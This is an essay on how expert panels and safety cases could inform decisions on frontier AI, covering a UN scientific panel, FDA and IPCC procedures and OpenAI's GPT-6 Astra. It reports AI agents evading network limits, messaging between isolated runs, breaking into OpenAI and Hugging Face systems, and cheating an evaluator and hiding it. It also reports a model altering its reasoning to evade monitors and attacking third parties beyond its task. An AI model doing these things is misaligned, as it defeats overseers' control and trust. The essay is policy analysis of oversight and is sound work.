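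The United States then insisted on a recorded vote on the list, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The members' term began on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who its delegate said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.

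The British delegate supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. The resolution contains no such procedures. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the procedures.

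The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa describes the approach as deliberately cautious, since the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

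One of those findings is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can accept this as easily as someone who puts it at 20 percent. The finding is useful to a government that had assumed such guarantees existed, but it does not help a government choose between the two estimates. A panel that looks for statements everyone can accept will tend to produce many like this one.

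In its report's disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that some members may disagree with a finding, but not which finding or how many members objected. The panel plans to update the report, and The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* says a more comprehensive one should follow in 2027.

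### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It summarises what OpenAI's agents did between May and July, while the company was training and evaluating them on cybersecurity tasks. No human directed the individual steps. The agents evaded limits on their network access, passed messages between runs that OpenAI had intended to isolate from each other, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also cheated an evaluator and attempted to conceal the cheating.

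About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that OpenAI had not designed for this, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. The known damage was small. Scientific American reported in July that the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

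The incident has two explanations, and they call for different remedies. OpenAI may have neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better isolation and monitoring would have prevented most of it. But the agents also pursued a goal that no developer had given them, which researchers call misalignment. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that misalignment is harder to fix because making a system more competent can often reduce ordinary mistakes but may only make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal. A council deciding on expansion would want to know which explanation matters more, because if it is misalignment, a more capable model could be more dangerous behind the same safeguards.

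The panel accepts both explanations and calls the second the more serious concern. By loss of control it means that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It discusses what happened in 2026 separately from what might happen later, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the panel does not predict such a loss, "nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence" that the systems will stay controllable.

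That wording gives optimists no excuse to cite the end of the incident as proof that humans are in control, and pessimists no excuse to cite the panel for a forecast of disaster. But a minister cannot learn from it how likely the panel's members think disaster is. Any single figure would have depended on the method of pooling their estimates, but the panel could have published the range.

The brief makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for decision-makers. The press release is blunter. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quotes a panel member as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". So Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report, presented the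 brief as a call for action. Few people outside government will have read further than this, so in practice the panel had recommended action.

Its second brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit in November, covered how countries can build AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel tells governments they can use existing systems, adapt openly available ones or build their own. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes documented benefits from task-specific systems in health and agriculture. It also reports that people can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some less common languages.

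The brief is about development, but this is also relevant to expansion. If a country can get much of what it needs from narrow or existing systems, it loses less when a council delays the next frontier model. The panel calls the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. This weakens one argument for haste, but it doesn't show that the gains will be small.

### Text that describes disagreement, and words with fixed meanings

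Bengio's other project, the *International AI Safety Report*, is older than the UN panel. About 100 experts worked on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Bommasani calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy but not a way of forming a consensus, because its writers can only report agreement that already exists. They also decide which sources are good enough, and can use work that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

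The *International AI Safety Report* records dissent by describing the rival positions. The 2025 edition set out three on loss of control: some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition sometimes adds numbers, as with the two groups of forecasters who gave different odds of six years' AI progress taking only two. A council learns more from this than from a sentence everyone can agree on. But "some experts" may mean half the field or three people, and a reader cannot tell which contributors hold which view.

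The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a stricter vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. Authors who cannot justify a probability can still state their confidence in a finding, which would suit much of what is known about AI agents.

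However, a council should not copy the likelihood scale unchanged. Under its definitions, an event with a 20 percent chance is "unlikely", whether that event is rain or human extinction. The scale was made for a field in which the main findings are probable, whereas the AI dispute is largely about whether the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, 1 percent or far less. David Budescu and colleagues also found in 2009 that people interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to even odds than the IPCC intended, and understood them better when the numbers appeared beside them. An AI panel could print the numbers and add finer steps below 1 percent.

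The IPCC's authors try to agree on findings through discussion rather than by voting. When they cannot agree, they can set out alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments, as Bommasani describes. Their full reports run to thousands of pages, so most governments rely on a summary for policymakers. Delegates of the member governments meet with the authors to review that summary and must approve every sentence by consensus. The authors can reject wording that the full report does not support. Governments therefore have considerable power over what the summary omits and emphasises, but much less over the claims it contains.

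### Votes on set questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices, asks its advisory committees for individual votes instead of a joint text. It convenes outside specialists in public, lets the manufacturer and its own staff present the evidence, and asks the specialists specific questions. The members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a respected colleague, and then each explains their vote aloud. The agency makes the final decision and may overrule them.

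Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the recommendations of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA disagreed with 22 percent of the recommendations, so the advice carried a lot of weight without being binding. In about three quarters of the disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than its advisers, for instance by refusing a product they had favoured.

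Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. It later analysed more of the data and found a small benefit at a high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, none said yes, and one was uncertain. The committee gave more support to a narrower claim, that Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease, with five members agreeing and six uncertain.

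In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, using an approval pathway it had not asked the committee to consider. It reasoned that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Three committee members resigned. In 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue the drug.

The FDA had the right to overrule its advisers, but the way it did so is open to objection. It asked them whether patients had benefited, received an almost unanimous answer, and then based its approval on a different question, whether removing amyloid predicts a benefit. A council could do the same if its advisers said that a model's safeguards were inadequate and it then approved the release because the developer had promised to monitor users. To prevent this, a deciding body that wants to rely on a new ground should first put that ground to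 its advisers. Because the advisers' votes were public and the questions were precise, outsiders could at least see what the FDA had done. They would find it much harder to show that a government had disregarded a broad consensus about risks and opportunities.

### Three advisers who contradict themselves

Precise questions create their own difficulty. Suppose three advisers assess a new model, and the council has decided to refuse permission only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards would fail.

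| Adviser | Is the system dangerous? | Would the safeguards fail? | So, refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent. B thinks the model is dangerous but trusts the safeguards, and C expects the safeguards to fail but sees little danger in the model, so both would allow it. Only A believes both that the model is dangerous and that the safeguards would fail. Yet the committee holds, by two to one on each question, that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards would fail, and that the council should allow it.

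Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that no method of combining advisers' opinions can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all advisers equal influence, apply the same rule to every question and always produce consistent answers for the group.

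Asking advisers for probabilities does not remove the problem either. Suppose A gives an 80 percent chance that the system is dangerous and an 80 percent chance that the safeguards would fail if it is, which makes a 64 percent chance of harm. B's answers are 80 and 10 percent and C's are 10 and 80, so both conclude that the chance of harm is 8 percent. The committee will report 64 percent if it multiplies the median answers to the two questions, but 8 percent if it takes the median of the advisers' conclusions.

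In October 2014, an FDA panel considered Watchman, a heart implant intended to prevent strokes. The panel voted unanimously that the device was safe, but narrowly voted that its effectiveness had not been shown. It then voted, also narrowly, that the device's benefits outweighed its risks. Every member could have voted consistently, yet the agency could cite the panel's votes to justify either approving or rejecting the device. The agency approved it the following year.

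A chair who can guess how the advisers will vote can therefore choose the recommendation by choosing the question. A single vote on whether to allow the model produces permission, while separate votes on danger and safeguards produce a refusal. The deciding body should settle in advance whether the separate answers determine the recommendation or only explain it. It should also publish each adviser's full row of answers, because the totals do not show that B and C reject each other's reason for allowing the model.

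There is a good case for basing the recommendation on the separate answers. They give the council reasons it can test and repeat to the public, while the two votes for permission rest on beliefs that most of the committee rejects. But this method would stop a model that two of the three advisers would allow. It also encourages tactical voting, because C, who wants the model released, could change the result by claiming to trust the safeguards. Public explanations make that riskier for C but cannot prevent it.

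The council will often do better to postpone the vote, because the table also shows what to investigate. A and B disagree only about the safeguards, and an adversarial test might settle that. A and C disagree only about what the system can do. If the council had asked only for a final recommendation, it would have learned little more than that the advisers were split.

### Whether to publish the disagreement

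Consensus is useful in international politics because a government finds it harder to dismiss a statement that scientists from Russia, China and the United States have all accepted. Publishing a range of expert estimates lets every government pick the one that suits it, and can make one eccentric scientist's view look as well supported as the view of most other experts.

An advisory body that reports only what its experts agree on can leave out important risks. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC found no basis for it in the published literature. The summary disclosed the omission, but a planner who used the range would have prepared only for the part of the problem that scientists understood best. *The Limits of Consensus*,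 published that year by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that policymakers also needed to hear about the possibilities on which scientists could not agree.

That argument is stronger for AI, because experts disagree about most of what a council would want to know about catastrophic risk. The panel could still use consensus text for what tests and investigations have established, such as what the agents did at Hugging Face. For forecasts, it should publish each member's estimate, the exact question, and the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates. Readers can then see whether a low estimate has one supporter or 20.

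Whether dissenters should sign their names is less clear. An FDA committee member has to defend a vote in public, which discourages careless votes. But a member of the UN panel may face a government or employer at home that dislikes the opinion. Publishing dissents anonymously, with the reasons and the number of supporters, would protect such members and still give readers most of the benefit. Politicians might quote whichever dissent they liked, as critics will say, but they already do this with experts outside the panel, and a written dissent at least appears beside the majority's answer to it.

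### Whether to recommend

A panel that may not prescribe is easy to mock because it describes a danger and leaves governments to work out what to do. Others criticize it for prescribing without admitting it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" conceals political choices, because somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. In his view, UN bodies have treated the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and asked only how to manage it. The press also finds recommendations in the panel's work. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* presents independent third-party testing as a recommendation of the July report.

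McNeil is right that no choice of subjects is neutral, but that doesn't mean the panel should start issuing instructions, because how much risk the public should bear remains a political choice. Limiting the panel to assessments is also politically useful, since governments that reject international regulation may still read them. The United States voted against the panel's members despite this limit.

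The panel can avoid much of the difficulty by giving conditional advice. It could write that if a council wants to keep the chance of a serious breach below one in a thousand, existing tests cannot show that a given kind of agent meets that limit. The council would still choose the limit, and the experts would be responsible for judging whether the tests can show that an agent meets it. The ozone treaty's assessment panels similarly give governments options, while the European Union's scientific panel can formally alert the regulator to a particular model.

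### Who sits on the panel, and who approves its text

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke notes that governments of all kinds wanted to protect the panel from the industry's influence, but doubts that they have succeeded. The usual reply is that much of the expertise is inside the companies and that members must disclose their interests.

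Evidence from medicine supports a rule on financial ties that is stricter than disclosure but stops short of a ban. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied votes on FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about a 63 percent chance of voting for it, against 52 percent for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that an exclusive tie to the applicant is the main concern. An AI panel could let a laboratory's employee explain how training works but exclude that person from voting or drafting text on the employer's own model.

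The panel would still depend on industry for evidence if it had no industry members. For the September brief, it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation, and a panel of professors would have needed the same documents. A right to obtain evidence from the companies would probably make the panel more independent than stricter membership rules would.

The UN itself can also influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital technologies office to support the panel alone, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

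Governments do not approve them either, as they do the IPCC's. Developing countries wanted some channel for guidance from governments, and richer countries firmly opposed it. Supporters of approval argue that a government that has accepted a summary sentence by sentence cannot easily deny the science later. Critics object that material is lost in the process. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates removed an IPCC summary's figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. The IPCC's defenders can answer that the material stayed in the full public report.

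The decisive objection to requiring approval for frontier AI is probably the time it takes. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised. The July report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel published its September brief about two months after the Hugging Face incident became public. It managed this partly by accepting less scrutiny, since thematic briefs receive less scientific review than the annual report and this one came out as an "advance unedited version". If the US and Chinese governments had had to approve every sentence, the brief might never have been published.

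Governments could instead approve the panel's procedure before they know what it will find. They would agree on which questions it must answer, how it records dissent and who must recuse themselves, and then not edit its text. A government could still reject a finding it disliked, but it would find it harder to complain that the panel had made up the rules along the way. The resolution leaves room for this, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its wider agreement on digital technology.

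## The questions to be answered before expansion is allowed

Before experts can advise on a training run or a release, somebody has to decide what to ask them. A deciding body would need answers to at least six questions:

1. What can the system do?
2. What happens if its safeguards fail, and can anyone undo it?
3. Can the developer contain and monitor the system?
4. Who gains from it, and what does waiting cost?
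5. What will others do if this body refuses?
6. What finding would change the answer?

### What a good answer looks like

To learn what a system can do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, using the tools and permissions a customer or a thief could give it. The developer has the fullest evidence. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent ones such as METR and Apollo Research, can check parts of it if the developer gives them access. When testers show that a model has broken into a well-protected system, others can confirm it by repeating the attack. A report that the model could not do something is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have lacked the right method, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

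The body should ask what would happen if the safeguards failed, however unlikely the developer thinks this is. A good answer describes who would suffer, how fast the harm would spread, who could stop it and what damage would remain. A developer that hosts a model can switch it off, but that does not recover stolen data. Developers know too little about hospitals, banks and power grids to answer alone, so the body would also have to ask the people who run them and the national agencies that deal with cyberattacks. Their estimates are fairly reliable for attacks that resemble past ones, but nobody has comparable experience of a system that escapes human control.

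Whether the developer can contain a system is partly a matter of counting. Suppose a council wants the chance of a serious breach to be below one in a thousand per task, and testers run n tasks without seeing one. If the true chance is p, the probability of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)^n

If a model commits a breach in one task per thousand, testers need to run 2,995 tasks before the chance of seeing no breach falls below 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, n clean tests rule out a breach rate above 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

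Developers say they do not rely on a single safeguard. Suppose a sandbox, a closed environment in which the model runs, fails once in a hundred attempts, and a monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts. But a model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at hiding its activity from the monitor, in which case the figure is closer to one in a hundred. Today the developer supplies nearly all the evidence on how often the safeguards fail and whether their failures are independent, and outsiders see only a sample of it.

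Developers are also the main source of information on benefits, where their conflict of interest is clearest. A good answer compares the new model with the models people already have. If a drug laboratory can do the same work with last year's system, a six-month delay does it little harm. If the new model finds software flaws that older ones miss, a delay leaves defenders without it while attacks continue. Customers, health ministries and economists could check such claims, but a public body would have to ask and pay them to do it.

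A refusal achieves less if somebody else soon builds the same thing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. They want a global halt, so they have a reason to stress that partial pauses fail, though companies that want no pause at all use the same argument. Intelligence services probably know more than either group but do not publish it. A six-month pause may still be worthwhile if developers use it to repair a known fault.

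The body should also ask both sides what would change their minds. A usable answer names a measurement, a value, the person who will take the measurement and what follows from the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies already set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. Developers may revise these policies as they learn more, which makes scientific sense but weakens the promise, because a company that reaches its limit can also rewrite it. Opponents of a release are no more helpful to the body if they cannot name any test result that would satisfy them.

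### How a safety case works

Engineers in dangerous industries combine such answers in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which takes more thought than following a general list of rules.

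Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to write software. The developer starts with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, for instance that the agent, working on the bank's closed network, will cause less than $10 million of damage in a year. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims: the agent cannot reach the payment system, leak customers' data or get harmful code past the reviewers. The evidence might include a record of attempted break-ins, a test of the network, and the share of planted faults that the reviewers caught.

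Someone else then challenges the argument by looking for reasons it might fail, which engineers call defeaters. A challenger might point out that the testers used an older version of the agent, or that the reviewers rely on the same AI to check its code. The developer has to answer the objection, collect more evidence, narrow the claim or give up. This structure also shows how doubts add up. If the bank is 90 percent sure of each of the three smaller claims, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 73 percent sure that all three are true.

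A safety case can be worthless if the people responsible for it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they missed dangers the safety case should have revealed.

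### OpenAI's proposal for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, and to deploy. OpenAI took up this idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

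The documentation would cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some details. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. They would also store agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

卜 describes OpenAI's review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another employee looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

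A dissent report is a sensible precaution against the complacency that ruined the Nimrod's safety case. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so using or releasing the finished model would need a separate case. The company has since closed part of that gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

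In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on listing risks, and a list does omit risks nobody has thought of. He would also treat an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence of what the model will do when the safeguard fails.

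OpenAI does not want governments to hold a similar veto. In September it also proposed international technical standards for measuring capabilities and judging safeguards, and governments would decide whether to put them into law. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend the standards as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval. OpenAI thus accepts a duty to produce an argument but does not accept that a public body may reject it. A council could ask for the same documents and give itself a veto.

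### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A minister can receive an excellent safety case and not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely, because decisions are more hurried and AI can write documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the subject. The paper proposes that decision-makers should have to show that they understand what they are deciding.

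They divide this understanding into two files. The understanding basis describes the system in its surroundings and contains the safety case. It has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it does not. It must also identify any "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but help people understand how something works, such as a map that leaves out most of a city, and justify them as true enough for this decision. The decision basis sets out what the decision is for, what follows if it is wrong, and why the body is making this decision and not another. Someone who understands a model perfectly may still be answering the wrong question, for example whether to release it to everyone when a limited trial would do.

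The decision-maker then writes a personal statement that she understands enough to decide. She should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how it would change if the facts did, challenge it, and say how the case could be revised. She can rely on an engineer for one part if she records why she trusts that engineer. She also lists what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A minister who can't explain how a test works can still decide if she knows what follows from its result. If she doesn't know whether the safeguards depend on that test, she should find out or postpone the decision.

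Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks, starting from a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was not capable enough at scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, to cause severe harm. That case was a poor fit because it covered use inside Google and its threshold for severe harm was apparently above $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team added controls and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence. The trial suggests that the method can improve a decision. But the team never gave anyone the tests it designed for decision-makers, so the trial does not show whether the method can catch a minister who only pretends to understand.

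The team also sketched how to apply the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's argument underlies the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Since no such system exists, the understanding basis has to cover a category of systems and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that the method was still usable and exposed the less well justified parts of the argument. For instance, the book's claim that "anything remotely like current techniques" would be fatal treats many possible systems as one kind, and a reader should ask whether that simplification is true enough.

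For a government considering the treaty, the basis for its decision would matter most. If it joins an unnecessary halt, people lose the benefits of more advanced AI for perhaps decades, and the United States loses its lead. If it refuses a necessary one, the mistake may be fatal and impossible to correct. The government must also explain why it prefers a halt to the alternatives Scher and colleagues list, which include licensing, a joint international project and racing ahead while slowing opponents. A minister could accept all the book's claims about superintelligence and still lack a reason to sign, for example if she expects a large country to cheat and doubts that inspectors would notice.

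### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without needing approval from any public body. A few weeks later, it proposed safety cases for training. Asking the six questions about the release shows how much outsiders could have known about it.

Astra's capabilities were the best documented part. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks. There is little reason to doubt these findings, but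 they show only the minimum Astra can do.

The evidence on control is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a long chapter on monitorability, or how well the model can be monitored. This depends partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* summarises tests of whether the model could alter this reasoning on request. For reasoning of medium length, Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the chain of thought would have had nothing to check. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor.

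AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. In simulated environments with no access to real systems, the model attacked third parties in more than a quarter of runs, several times as often as its predecessor. It often did so after recognising the task's limits in its reasoning. The attacks became much rarer when the testers stated that everything not listed was off limits. A simulation cannot show how often this would happen in real use, but the result comes from a public institute that does not sell the model, and it gave customers a reason to write stricter instructions.

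Most of what the public knows about containment comes from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the procedure in use in August. Automated systems monitored the model's activity and were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the responsible teams were alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Half an hour is a long time when a model can attack a network without help. The monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

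There are reasons not to rely on the company's account alone. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the attack on Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

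OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI says, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three broke rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute matters to anyone who reads an OpenAI safety case, because the value of the dissent report depends on its author's willingness to displease the company.

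The remaining questions had poor answers or none. OpenAI hosts Astra and can withdraw it, but there seems to be no published estimate of the damage to banks, hospitals or governments if its safeguards failed. The company expects AI to do most security work soon, which would benefit defenders, but it did not have to tell anyone what defenders would have lost if it had waited another month. OpenAI later cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. That gap of about seven weeks gives a rough idea of how long a delay the company itself can bear.

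No one had to estimate what competitors would do if OpenAI held Astra back, either. The Critical level triggers stronger safeguards but does not rule out release. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. That comparison is informative, but a model can be better than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. OpenAI later proposed shared limits, with monitorability as the first check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a machine-assisted summary, notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how to pass it.

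| Question about Astra | What the public could learn | What the answer rested on |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | OpenAI's report and expert-led tests |
| What if its safeguards fail? | OpenAI can withdraw the model; apparently no estimate of wider damage | Largely unanswered |
| Can OpenAI contain and monitor it? | Its reasoning is harder to monitor, and it sometimes exceeds its task | Partly AISI's tests, but for containment OpenAI's word |
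| Who gains, and what does waiting cost? | A general case for better cyber defence | OpenAI's word on gains, nothing on waiting |
| What will others do after a refusal? | Nothing specific | No answer |
| What would change the answer? | The level that triggers stronger safeguards, but no clear limit for refusing release | OpenAI's word |

Some answers may soon depend less on OpenAI's word. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi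 welcomes the agreements but points out that they give outside evaluators less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

### Who has to prove what

How much the gaps in the table matter depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must produce the evidence, an unanswered question is a reason to refuse. If the burden is on those who want to stop a release, Astra goes ahead unless they can show that it is dangerous.

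The United States has tried both rules on other products. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, which was known to cause cancer. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail, and the agency did not ban the last type in use until 2024. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, have to produce the evidence themselves. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe. She did not have to know that it caused severe birth defects, which doctors established only later.

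The case for making frontier AI developers bear the burden of proving safety is strong, mainly because they have the model, the test results and the staff. A regulator that had to prove danger would depend on evidence from the company that benefits if no danger is found. The rule also gives developers a reason to invest in better tests, since they need a good safety case to sell their products.

Requiring evidence of safety before expansion hurts people who would have benefited from a safe system and developers too small to pay for the evidence. Large companies can use an expensive approval process to protect themselves from competitors. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, and a body that demands such proof in effect bans the technology, so it must decide how much evidence is enough. It could ask for less when a company wants to give a few hospitals access to a hosted model,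 and much more when the company wants to publish the weights.

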